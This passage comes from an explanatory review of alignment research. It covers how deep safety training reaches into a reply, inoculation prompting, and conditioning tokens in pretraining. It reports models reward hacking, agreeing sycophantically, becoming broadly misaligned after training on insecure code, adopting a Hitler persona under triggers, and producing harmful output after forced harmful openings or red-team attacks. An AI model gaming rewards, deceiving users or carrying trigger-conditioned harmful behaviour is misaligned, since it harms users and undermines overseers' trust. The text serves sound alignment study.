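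Chen and colleagues froze a base model and trained only an addition $\Delta W$ to its output matrix $W$, so that the scores became $(W + \Delta W)h$. They trained it to match all of the chat model's next-token probabilities for the same text. The modified model could therefore choose different words, but it still computed $h$ from a given text exactly as the base model did. They call whatever $\Delta W$ captures "superficial knowledge". The table shows their results for Llama 2.

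| Test | Model size | Base model | Base with new output layer | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics, accuracy | 7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| | 13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| Truthful and informative answers | 7B | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| | 13B | 23% | 55% | 71% |
| Toxicity score, lower is better | 7B | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | 13B | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Unsafe responses to harmful requests | 7B | 66% | 0% | 0% |
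| | 13B | 80% | 0% | 0% |

The new output layer reproduced all of the measured gain in safety, but only a little over half of the gain in mathematics. On a problem about the total price of three kinds of pastry, the base model added the prices per dozen and ignored how many dozens there were. With the new output layer, it worked in steps and correctly found subtotals of \$204, \$160 and \$330. The better layout led to better reasoning, but the model still added the subtotals incorrectly, giving \$894 instead of \$694. The chat model gave the correct total.

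The safety result supports only a limited conclusion. The state $h$ contains information the base model has computed about a request, probably including whether it is harmful, and a new output layer can use this information to choose "I cannot" over "Sure". This adjustment is shallow in the network, but it could change the response to every harmful request that the base model detects. The safety scores also come from ordinary test prompts, so they don't establish whether the output-layer model and the chat model would respond alike to a persistent user.

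### Superficiality as the length of a program

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace the disputed words "knowledge" and "style" with a quantity. They ask how much information someone must add to a model to reach a given score. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, the complexity is

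$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\operatorname{len}(P) : \operatorname{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

Here $P_\theta$ is a program that can use the model, and $\operatorname{len}(P)$ is the program's length in bits, not counting the model's weights. A program that solves word problems might need only a short prompt if it can use a model, but otherwise it would have to include everything needed to understand English and do the sums. In this framework, the hypothesis is that many tasks with no short solution gain one when the program can use a pretrained model.

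No procedure can compute the length of the shortest program exactly, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for short programs of three kinds. Some contained a compressed prompt, some contained compressed examples for fine-tuning the model, and some contained the weights of an adapter. Each program gives an upper limit on the complexity, because a shorter one may exist. URIAL, which uses a prompt, and LIMA, which fine-tunes on a small set of examples, can then be seen as two ways of looking for a short program.

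One program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, brought the pretrained Olmo 3 32B to 72.2% on grade-school mathematics. Without any adaptation, none of the three models studied exceeded 29.6%. A program of about 151 kilobytes raised the score to 78.4%, and much larger ones added little. They also use these results to answer Raghavendra and colleagues, arguing that a short program can reach a high score even if the highest possible score takes far more information.

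They then compared models at different stages of training. Pretraining made high scores possible, but reaching the best ones often took programs of megabytes to gigabytes. For the pretrained SmolLM3 3B, performance in mathematics levelled off only at about 6.2 gigabytes. They conclude that after post-training, less than a kilobyte was enough for strong performance, though their more detailed results show performance levelling off at about 10,000 bits, or 1.25 kilobytes. The developers had included training data for both the mathematics and the instruction-following tests in post-training, which may explain part of the drop in program size.

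The final figure measures how much a user must still supply after post-training. Whatever post-training added to $\theta$ no longer counts towards the program's length, so the fall does not mean that post-training itself added less than a kilobyte.

A short program can still change behaviour substantially. "Admit when you are unsure" and "Never admit when you are unsure" are almost equally short, but they require opposite behaviour in any conversation where the model is unsure. In the earlier example with two personas, the factor of 81 that made the careful persona dominant corresponds to only $\log_2 81$, or about 6.3 bits. A few bits can select a complicated pattern of behaviour if the model already contains it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using their measure to assess how much releasing a model's weights makes unsafe tasks easier, and in that setting a short program would be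 a reason for concern.

Program length is also weak evidence of durability. It measures the information needed to reach a given average score on one task, not whether the behaviour spreads to other tasks, holds up when a user argues against it, or survives more training. A 20-word system prompt and thorough training could produce the same score and differ on all three.

### How far into a reply safety training reaches

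Safety researchers also use "depth" to mean how far into a reply the effect of training extends. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give identical next-token probabilities and grows as they differ. They compared Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their chat versions by giving the models harmful answers to 330 harmful requests. Each chat model differed from its base model most over the first few tokens and much less afterwards.

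The first tokens of a reply have a large effect. Llama 2 7B Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of the requests. When Qi and colleagues made the base model begin with one of five such phrases, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. For Gemma 7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. So a base model can continue a refusal it would seldom start. When the chat models had to continue from the opening tokens of a harmful answer, their rate of harmful output rose from near zero to over 50%. This change is shallow if depth is judged by resistance to pressure.

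Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to the data. People who write example refusals rarely write one that starts to comply and then stops. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is rarely trained to recover from one.

*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) derives a similar result mathematically for training that reduces the expected harm of whole replies while a KL penalty keeps the model close to its base version. Let $h_t$ be the expected harm of the finished reply, given its first $t$ tokens. Each new token can raise or lower $h_t$, and the harm of the finished reply equals the initial expectation $h_0$ plus all these changes.

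To find how training adjusts the weights, Young multiplies the reply's harm by the gradient of its log-probability and averages over replies. Both quantities are sums over positions, but most of the products average to zero. A change in expected harm before position $t$ is already fixed when the model chooses token $t$, and the changes after it average to zero whatever that token is. Only the products from the same position remain:

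$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[H] = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Cov}(h_t, g_t \mid y_{<t})\big]$$

Here $H$ is the harm of a finished reply of $T$ tokens, $g_t$ is the gradient of the log-probability of token $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the reply before that token. The covariance is large when the choice of token strongly affects the expected harm, and zero when every choice leads to the same harm. Suppose a model begins 60% of its replies with "Sorry", which always leads to a harm of 0, and 40% with "Sure", which always leads to a harm of 1. The gradient with respect to the score for "Sure" is $0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.24$ at the first token and zero at every later token, because by then the harm no longer depends on what the model writes.

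Young defines the "harm horizon" as the last position that can affect the harm. Beyond it, only the KL penalty remains, which pulls the model towards its base version. If later tokens matter slightly, the gradient there is small instead of zero. Young concludes that better optimisation or more data cannot make standard training deep, and that the objective has to change, for example by rewarding the model for abandoning a harmful reply at any point.

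That conclusion depends on the harm horizon being short. The theorem assumes that harm is a known function of the output, and it applies to one fixed prompt at a time. In practice, a reply that begins with "Sure" may turn out to be useless or break off with a warning, so later tokens can still affect the harm. Young also shows that training on early tokens incidentally changes later ones, because all positions share the same weights. A difference from the base model late in a reply therefore does not by itself show that the model has learned to recover. The paper offers a possible explanation of what Qi and colleagues measured, but it has no experiments to test it.

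Supervised fine-tuning, which trains on every token of a given refusal, needs a different explanation. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) argues that once a refusal has begun, the base model already predicts the rest, so training on the later tokens changes little. The paper proves that if the base model gives each later token a probability above $1-\varepsilon$, the gradient of its predictions there is less than $C\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$, where $C$ is a constant. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the limit is $0.2C$. In two Llama base models, the measured probabilities did rise after the opening, which fits the general idea, but only to around 0.5, where the limit is $C$ and the theorem guarantees no reduction in the gradient.

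This explanation doesn't involve chat markers, so the same thing could happen in documents. If an article opens with the statement that an AI admits its mistakes, much of what follows may be easy to predict. A story in which the AI starts to bluff and then corrects itself would put an informative token in the middle of the behaviour. Qi and colleagues did this with training examples that start harmfully and then return to a refusal. Those examples made the chat model differ from the base model at later tokens in harmful answers, and often made it more robust.

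*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes the later part of a reply as incompletely trained. On harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, the KL divergence between the chat and base models fell from about 1.8 early in the reply to about 0.5 later. The tokens that the base model rated as more probable than the chat model did were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words, and few were explicitly harmful. However, this token comparison used the Llama 3.1 base model and the Llama 3 chat model, so some differences may come from the change of version.

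When they lowered the scores of such tokens during generation, harmful output after a forced four-token opening fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, and results on most tests of general ability changed little. They take this as evidence that these tokens are part of the weakness. But the penalty grew with the gap between the two models' scores, so it pushed the whole reply away from the base model. The result shows that strengthening the effect of chat training later in a reply can prevent harmful output, but it doesn't show that formatting is the cause.

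The training procedure also affects how far into a reply the change extends. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged order of training with standard direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour the better of two replies. Across three models, the staged version suppressed the tokens of unsafe replies about three times as strongly in total. Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression was 9.0, compared with 3.3 under the standard method, and the models better resisted forced harmful openings. Chat training can therefore reach well beyond the first few tokens. Even where it changes only the opening of the output, the model may still internally represent the reply as harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that internal signs of harm become clearer as the reply goes on.

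## Behaviour taught by prompts

A system prompt such as "If you are not sure of a fact, say so plainly" leaves the weights unchanged, so its effect ends when the developer deletes it. Later text in the conversation can also weaken it. Since URIAL performed nearly as well as chat training on ordinary questions, any difference in depth between prompting and training should appear when other text in the context conflicts with the desired behaviour.

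### Prompted and trained characters

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, compared the two under this kind of pressure. They wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements for each of 11 personas, such as sarcastic, loving and misaligned. They gave each persona to three small chat models by putting the constitution in a system prompt, steering the models' activations, or training the models.

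The training had two stages. In the first, another model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered questions with the constitution in its system prompt, and Maiya and colleagues used direct preference optimisation to train the smaller model to favour those answers over its own. In the second, the smaller model wrote letters, diary entries and biographies about itself and held conversations with a copy of itself, and was then trained on 12,000 of these texts. The researchers removed the constitution from the training data in both stages.

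Researchers tested the personas by adding instructions such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only" to 500 questions and having a classifier predict which persona had written each answer. The prompted models often reverted to sounding like a generic assistant. Steering preserved the personas better than prompting in two of the models but did poorly in Qwen 2.5 7B. The trained models kept their personas best on average.

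In a harder test, the original model answered a question in its usual voice, and a trained version then responded to "Tell me more". The table shows how well the classifier recognised the persona in that second answer. The F1 score combines the classifier's misses and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.

| Model | After the first stage | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
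| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

The self-descriptions may have helped, but the second stage also added about 8 million tokens to the first stage's 6 million, so some of the gain could come from longer training.

The role-play test favours training partly because only a prompted model has an earlier instruction to drop. If it stops being sarcastic when told not to role-play, it is following the latest instruction. A trained model now responds in character naturally. The result therefore shows that training changed the default, but it does not show that the character would survive a long argument with a user.

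The classifier may also have relied mostly on tone, though there is some evidence that the content changed too. The misaligned persona's constitution favours plausible but misleading advice, and training on it lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by 8 to 19 percentage points across the three models.

### Copying a prompt into the weights

Context distillation trains a model to behave without a prompt as it would have behaved with one. Askell and colleagues introduced it in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). The loss compares two sets of predictions for the same text:

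$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid c, x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

Here $c$ is the prompt, $x$ is the rest of the text, $p_0$ is the original model with its weights frozen, and $p_\theta$ is the copy in training. Only the original model receives the prompt. Suppose the original model would admit ignorance 90% of the time and the copy 20% of the time. If guessing is the only alternative, the loss is about 1.15, and it reaches zero when the copy also admits ignorance 90% of the time.

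This loss doesn't train the copy to keep to the prompted behaviour more firmly than the prompted model does. If the training texts include users who write "just give me the number", and the prompted model then guesses, the copy learns to guess too. If they include no such users, the loss doesn't determine how the copy responds to them. The copy does avoid one weakness of the prompted model, because it has no system prompt that a user could tell it to ignore.

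The first stage of Maiya and colleagues' training closely resembles context distillation, and its results fit this analysis. Models trained with only that stage kept their personas better than prompted models when told to stop role-playing. They were less reliable when the conversation already contained an answer in another voice. This is only indirect evidence about context distillation, because the training answers came from a different model and the training also pushed the smaller model away from its own answers.

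### Training with the prompt and testing without it

Inoculation prompting turns this procedure around. The developer keeps a prompt in the training data and removes it afterwards, so that a behaviour in the data does not become the default. It has four steps:

1. Take training examples that show a wanted and an unwanted behaviour together.
2. Before each example, add an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour. Leave the answers as they are.
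3. Fine-tune the model on these examples as usual.
4. Remove the instruction and test the model on new questions.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish, all in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered new questions in English but still often used capitals. After training on an even mix of Spanish and French answers instead, it used Spanish about 60% of the time, but when the instruction preceded only the Spanish examples, it reliably answered in French.

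The same method also reduced emergent misalignment. When every training example of insecure code was preceded by "You are a malicious, evil assistant", GPT-4.1 still learned to write insecure code but gave far fewer misaligned answers to other questions. The same sentence also reduced misaligned answers when the training examples showed cheating or harmless but eccentric opinions about art.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper with the same main title, tested whether useful skills survive. They trained Qwen 2 7B on programs that cheated by returning the one value a test expected, and put an instruction to write such code before each example. With two of the four instructions they tried, the trained model solved more problems correctly than the untrained model, although every example was a cheat. The examples could still teach the model Python syntax and how to follow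 instructions.

### Why an explanation limits the lesson

An answer is weaker evidence of what an assistant is like by default when the prompt already explains the answer. If an assistant writes insecure code for no apparent reason, the code is evidence of a malicious persona. But any persona that follows instructions could have written the same code if the prompt had asked for malice.

The size of the updates gives the same result. If an instruction raises the probability of a Spanish word from 0.01 to 0.95, the slope of the loss for that word shrinks from 0.99 to 0.05. Wichers and colleagues turn this idea into a rough formula for a whole trait:

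$$T_{\text{after}} - T_{\text{before}} = k\,(T^* - T_{\text{prompted}})$$

The left side is the change in the trait, measured without the prompt. $T^*$ is the level of the trait in the training answers, and $T_{\text{prompted}}$ is the level the prompt produces before training. The bracket is therefore the change left to learn when the prompt is present, and $k$ is the share of that change that carries over to text without the prompt.

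Suppose every training answer is in Spanish, the model never uses Spanish by default, and $k$ is 0.8. If the training prompts include an instruction that already produces Spanish 95% of the time, only 5 percentage points are left to learn, and after training the model answers in Spanish 4% of the time without the instruction. If the instruction is about punctuation instead, all 100 points are left to learn, and the model answers in Spanish 80% of the time without it.

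The formula suggests choosing the prompt that most strongly produces the unwanted behaviour before training. In four of five settings, how strongly a prompt did this correlated with how well it worked as an inoculation, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. The rule failed in the fifth setting, where the base model did not follow the instructions.

Tan and colleagues tested whether a prompt's meaning matters by giving a prompt a new meaning. They first trained Qwen2.5 7B to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob" and in capitals when told "You are Alice". They then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals. Using "You are Bob" in this second stage limited how much the model learned to answer in Spanish by default, about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish did. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals, so learned associations can produce this effect, but not reliably.

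Explaining a behaviour in the training prompt can also keep the model from learning a trait the developer wanted. Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on answers that were both playful and empathetic, with a prompt that asked for playfulness. The model learned neither trait. Asking for playful answers tends to make them empathetic too, so the model has less empathy left to learn.

### Reinforcement learning and mixed replications

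In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers, so the prompt affects both what it writes and how it learns from it. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. They found that models that learned to do this also became misaligned more broadly. According to Dubiński and colleagues, adding a prompt that allowed reward hacking reduced this wider misalignment by 75 to 90%, and Anthropic has begun using the method to train Claude models.

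The benefit depended on the training method. MacDiarmid and colleagues also rewrote the prompts of finished episodes so that they permitted hacking, then used those episodes for supervised fine-tuning. The resulting models were still misaligned, especially in tests where they acted as agents.

Attempts to reproduce the main result have had mixed results. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, which the model could pass only by cheating. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned without inoculation, but with it they scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny repeated the training five times in each condition. They also tried to get the same protection from documents, but failed. They note that Golechha and colleagues (2026) found no measurable benefit from inoculation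 prompting in the models they tested. The two groups used different training environments, so the difference in their results doesn't establish which feature of the training was responsible.

### How much depends on the wording

Small changes to a prompt's wording can greatly change its effect. Wichers and colleagues trained Gemma 2B Instruct on conversations in which the user was always right, which taught it to agree with wrong answers too. The prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced this tendency, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" removed much of the benefit. Tan and colleagues found that prompts mentioning "malice" almost eliminated emergent misalignment from insecure code, while prompts mentioning only "evil" worked somewhat less well.

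Riché and Warncke (2026) raised a more basic objection in *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*. If the same sentence precedes every training example, a model can learn to show the behaviour only after that sentence, whatever the sentence means. Part of the apparent protection would then come from the sentence's absence at test time. In the formula, $k$ would be small, rather than the amount left to learn.

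This can't be the whole explanation, because prompts with irrelevant content usually do much worse. Tan and colleagues wrote a placebo prompt that closely resembled a working one but left out the insecure code, and it gave no protection. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) told a 120-billion-parameter model that it was in an unexplained "quarantine" mode, which did not help either.

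O'Brien and colleagues also followed Riché and Warncke's advice to vary the wording, using 64 paraphrases of an inoculation prompt so that the model could not rely on one fixed sentence. The varied prompts still reduced harmful advice more than the team's own method, midtraining with a new token, which had reduced it by an average of 31.5 percentage points. The model's behaviour could still depend on the prompt, though, because a model could learn to respond to what the paraphrases have in common.

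### When the misalignment returns

Dubiński and colleagues found such conditions by changing the system prompt at test time. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt, then tested it with prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". With these prompts, the model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but the original model and one trained on secure code did not.

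Another experiment trained models on 90 answers that matched facts about Adolf Hitler's life, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the models gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same unusual format as the 90 answers. The researchers retrained with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of ten training runs, this suppressed the persona when the model had no system prompt. Restoring the prompt brought the rate close to 100%. "When roleplaying, be funny!" also revived the persona in some models, as did the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

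In this case $k$ must have been close to zero. The inoculation prompt doesn't mention Hitler, so the original model would presumably almost never have given that name, and it had nearly everything left to learn. It learned to give the name, but little of this carried over to conversations without a system prompt. By contrast, when Wichers and colleagues estimated $k$ for everyday traits such as brevity and optimism, it was consistently close to 1. So inoculation can work in two ways. The model may have little to learn because the prompt already produces the trait, or, if the prompt explains the trait poorly, it may learn the whole trait but show it mainly under a condition, such as the presence of a system prompt.

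A different inoculation prompt for the same data asked for answers that a well-known 20th-century person might have given, which describes the data better. This prompt suppressed the persona in every run, and only very similar prompts brought the persona back.

Fine-tuning a model on its own answers, which is closer to reinforcement learning than using another model's answers, reduced misalignment in some models. Dubiński and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly and everything else truthfully and helpfully, then fine-tuned it on wrong answers under that prompt. When tested with the same prompt, the model gave misaligned answers to other questions 11.6% of the time if it had trained on its own answers, and 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. Training on its own answers also removed the misalignment under similar and opposite prompts. This method helped DeepSeek-V3.1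 but not Qwen3 32B.

In a related test on DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training answers also reduced misalignment under the original prompt, from 18.4% to 3.1%. That reasoning often describes the user as wanting a wrong answer, which gives the model another explanation for the behaviour.

### Shallow, or deep with a condition

A learned behaviour that appears only in one context could be shallow, like the effect of a prompt, and last only while the words that request it are present. Or it could be a broad change that needs a trigger. The trivia experiment suggests the second. The prompt told the model to be truthful about everything except trivia, but the misalignment appeared in answers to other questions, so the model was doing more than following the instruction.

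Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, also tested triggers that users cannot type. In three models of 27 to 32 billion parameters, they trained a new token to stand for a harmful trait while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. They then fine-tuned the models on harmful advice, with the token in place of the English prompt, and removed the token before testing.

Africa and Holmes compared their method with a variant of inoculation prompting that also mixes in examples without the harmful trait but keeps the English prompt. When given the English prompt, a model trained on dangerous sports advice gave misaligned answers 32% of the time after that variant and 0.1% of the time after training with the token. But the harmful behaviour returned when they put the token back, so inoculation had not removed the trait.

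Since the token had learned its meaning in advance, its reappearance in a prompt could have acted as a request for harmful advice. A control experiment by Africa and Holmes makes this less likely. They gave another new token the same internal values as the word "thing" and skipped the training that gave the first token its meaning. After fine-tuning on harmful advice paired with this new token, two of the three models gave harmful advice almost as readily in response to "thing" as to the token. Since "thing" isn't a request for harmful advice, fine-tuning must have created the connection.

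These results show that a trait that appears only under certain conditions can generalise widely. They provide less evidence about whether the trait resists argument or survives further training. Dubiński and colleagues cite Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who found that deliberately planted conditional behaviour persisted through later safety training, but conditional behaviour that arises as a side effect of inoculation might be less persistent.

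An experiment with the candour example could test whether the lesson is shallow or deep but conditional. A developer would fine-tune a model on replies that admit ignorance, each preceded by the same arbitrary word, and mix in ordinary conversations on other subjects without the word. The developer would then put the word before new kinds of question and compare the model's answers with those of a copy that had not had this fine-tuning. If the lesson is shallow, the word will prompt phrases such as "I may be wrong" in familiar settings, but the model will still guess when a user insists on a number. If the lesson is deep but conditional, the word will make the model candid about unfamiliar subjects, even when the user insists.

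The developer could then fine-tune both models on candid replies without the trigger word, and count how many each needs before it admits ignorance by default. If the first model needs fewer, its earlier training also changed how it learns when the trigger is absent. If both need the same number, the earlier training probably affects the model only when the trigger is present.

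## Behaviour tied to conditioning tokens

An inoculation prompt ties a behaviour to English words the model has already learned. A conditioning token can instead tie it to a symbol that has no meaning before training. A developer can therefore add the token to ordinary prose during pretraining, long before training the model on conversations.

### Tagging good and bad text

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tagged text in this way from the start of pretraining. They first scored every segment of the training data, meaning each sentence of prose or line of code. A segment $x^i$ received a "good" tag if its score $R(x^i)$ reached a threshold $t$, and a "bad" tag otherwise. The model then trained on the tagged text with the ordinary loss, which amounts to maximising

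$$\log p_\theta(c^1, x^1, c^2, x^2, \ldots, c^n, x^n)$$

where $c^i$ is the tag on segment $i$. To generate text, they started with the good tag and stopped the model from writing the bad one.

Korbak and colleagues tried to reduce toxic language, leaks of personal information and violations of a Python style guide in small models with 124 million parameters, trained on 3.32 billion tokens. The generated text's average toxicity score, as measured by a classifier, was 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 with tags.

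Tagging lets a model learn from bad text without imitating it, while filtering deletes that text. Filtering came first or second on all three goals, and beat tagging on Python style. But on personal information and Python style, it moved the models' predictions further from those of a much more capable model than any other method did.

Korbak and colleagues also compared tagging throughout pretraining with ordinary pretraining followed by tagged fine-tuning. The score for personal information was 0.0013 with tags throughout, 0.0018 with tags on only the last 1.6 billion tokens, and 0.0023 with tags on only about the last 300 million. The early tags also helped when another model wrote prompts to draw out personal information. That model needed ten rounds to raise the fully tagged model's score to the level the fine-tuned model reached after one, though the scores were still rising after ten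 rounds.

This comparison favours early tagging partly because the fully tagged model saw more tagged text, so it can't show whether the same number of tagged tokens would work better early or late. The tests also placed the good tag before the text, so they don't show how the model behaves without it.

### Tags as a warning signal

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tagged only the harmful text in the training data of 1.7-billion-parameter models. They inserted a warning token at random positions in each harmful passage, amounting to 5% of its length, so the models learned to predict the token when text was harmful. During generation, a search procedure checked how likely the token was to follow each possible continuation, discarded the half where it was most likely, and kept the most fluent of the rest.

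They also rewrote harmful web pages as educational text and added refusals and moral lessons. To see whether the effects would last, they taught the models to converse and refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned them on grade-school math. Afterwards, harmful requests succeeded 38.8% of the time against a model with ordinary pretraining. Keeping only the safest pretraining text raised the figure to 43.8%. The rewritten and added texts lowered it to 20.0%, and the full method, which included tags, lowered it to 8.4%.

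When the tags were introduced also seemed to matter. After the mathematics training, about 30% of attacks succeeded if the model first saw tags while learning to follow instructions, compared with about 8% if it saw them from pretraining. But the 8% result comes from the full method, which also included rewritten texts, while the late-tagged model had ordinary pretraining, so the rewritten texts may explain some of the gap. The model may also have kept its ability to recognise harmful text, which the search then used to avoid such text, rather than a weaker tendency to write it.

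### When the tag is missing

A model trained with tags may depend on them. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* using artificial grammars, which let them check every output. Five choices, each between two sets of rules, produced 32 grammars. Up to five tags before a sequence showed which choices had produced its grammar. Half of the training sequences had tags, and half had blanks in their place.

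At test time, the models received no tags and had to complete a sequence from its first few symbols. The table shows how often the result was grammatical.

| Tags revealed in training | 5-symbol prompt | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| One | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
| Three | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.6% |
| Five | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

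Training with one or three tags helped on long prompts, but three or five tags ruined performance on very short ones. After five symbols, probes found almost no usable information about the grammar in the activations of models trained with three or five tags, but they did find it in those of the untagged model. By 50 symbols, this difference had largely disappeared. Next-token loss measured without tags was almost identical for all the models, even at the fifth symbol, so a developer who monitored only the loss would have missed the failure.

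Higuchi and colleagues explain this with the same kind of mixture formula as before. Here $z$ is the kind of text that a tag identifies. Tagged training gives the model practice at continuing text of a known kind, $p(y \mid x, z)$, but less practice at recognising the kind from the text itself, $p(z \mid x)$. A long prompt makes the kind easy to recognise, and the model can then benefit from what it learned with the tags.

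Suppose a model admits ignorance 95% of the time after a "candid" tag and 20% of the time after a "careless" one. If it gets a short question with no tag and weights the two behaviours equally, it will admit ignorance 57.5% of the time. The model has learned how to be candid but not to be candid by default. Real language has many more cues than these grammars, so the failure might be less severe in a large model.

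### A control signal outside the text

*Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu et al., 2026) addresses a related weakness: anyone who can add text to a prompt can change the model's estimate of $p(z \mid x)$. For example, a few sentences in the style of an internet forum can make the model continue the text as a forum post. If the developer supplies $z$ directly, the model no longer has to infer it from the text.

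They replaced the two tags with 844 descriptive features derived from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into more specific parts. During pretraining, the model received a list of features present in or absent from the next stretch of text. A separate part of the network processed this list. The main network could use it, but the text could not alter it. They also spliced pieces of text together so that earlier text was less useful for predicting what came next, which made the model rely more on the features.

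The researchers tested the resulting 3-billion-parameter model by steering it towards a concept while an attacker added text to the request to try to remove the concept from the reply. When another language model wrote the attacks, the steered model kept 92% of its original concept score if the researchers had set the features from examples, and 88% if from a one-sentence description. Qwen2.5 3B Instruct and SmolLM3 3B, steered by ordinary prompts, kept 26% and 19%.

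A fairer comparison used Pythia 2.8B, fine-tuned on the same steered conversations with the concept stated in the prompt. Pythia kept 85% under this attack, so much of the benefit could come from the fine-tuning. But a stronger attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, removed 21 of 47 concepts from Pythia and only 2 of 37 from the new model. A smaller pair of models, matched in data and size, also favoured the separate channel. After the attacks, the model with the channel scored between 1.25 and 1.50 out of 2 for the concept, and the other model scored at most 0.83.

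This is good evidence that behaviour tied to a signal can resist pressure, as long as the developer controls the signal. But an attacker who wrote directly into the network's internal layers still removed most of the steering. If nobody supplies a signal, the model uses its own prediction of the next stretch's features, based on the text so far. The prompt then influences $z$ again, and Castillo and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might exploit this, though they expect it would require access to the weights. The method also requires a lot of computing power. They estimate that labelling enough text to avoid repeating any would take about half as much as pretraining.

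### Whether the network keeps behaviours apart

A switch can turn off one behaviour without damaging another only if the network handles the two separately. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) found that the order of the training data can affect whether it does so. They trained two-layer networks to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string. No tag indicated which, so the networks had to work it out from four examples.

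Some networks trained on equal amounts of both tasks throughout. For others, copying the last symbol made up 90% of the training data at first and 50% by the end. All 100 networks trained in the uneven order learned to do both tasks on new sequences, but only 22 of the 100 trained on the even mixture did. The researchers then fine-tuned the successful networks to refuse one of the tasks. Those from the even mixture also began refusing the other task, while those from the uneven order rarely did.

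The difference was visible inside the networks. When Bruijns and colleagues replaced the output of the second attention layer with its average, accuracy in networks trained on the even mixture fell to 51.9% for copying the first symbol and 42.9% for copying the last. In networks trained in the uneven order, it fell to 2.1% for the first symbol but stayed at 99.1% for the last. The refusals then used whichever parts of the network already performed the task.

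They found a similar advantage in a small artificial language, where networks later followed the rules more reliably if they had mostly seen rule-following sentences early on. The networks were tiny, their tasks were simple, and the refusal results for the even mixture come from 22 runs. Still, the findings suggest that a tag might control harmful behaviour more precisely if a developer introduced harmful text later in pretraining, after the model had learned from safe text.

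### Assigning unsafe behaviour to a new token

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether documents about a token can limit what a model later learns from harmful conversations. Their experiment had four steps:

1. Train Nemotron 3 Super, a base model with 120 billion parameters, on 300 million tokens of synthetic documents about a new "quarantine" token. Mix in 300 million tokens of text from its original pretraining.
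2. Teach it to converse with 200,000 ordinary conversations that never mention the token.
3. Fine-tune it on 18,447 conversations in which an assistant gives dangerous medical, financial or sports advice. Use system prompts that say the assistant is in the token's mode.
4. Test it with the prompt "You are an AI assistant", without the token.

In one of the documents, a user reports jaw pain and a heavy left arm, and an AI in quarantine mode recommends rest and ibuprofen. A researcher then explains in a note that the mode caused this advice and that the AI would normally have told the user to seek emergency care. The training loss excluded the token itself, and a version trained without this masking was markedly less safe.

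The main model was trained on documents about risky advice, rogue AIs and AIs that help malicious users. It gave risky advice in 21% of tests, compared with 49% for a model that had the same fine-tuning prompts but was not trained on the documents. Across six tests of broader misalignment, its average rate was 17%, compared with 41% for the other model. The main model could still learn in quarantine mode despite this training. When the harmful answers were in German, capitals, Shakespearean English or verse, it picked up the style and used it without the token.

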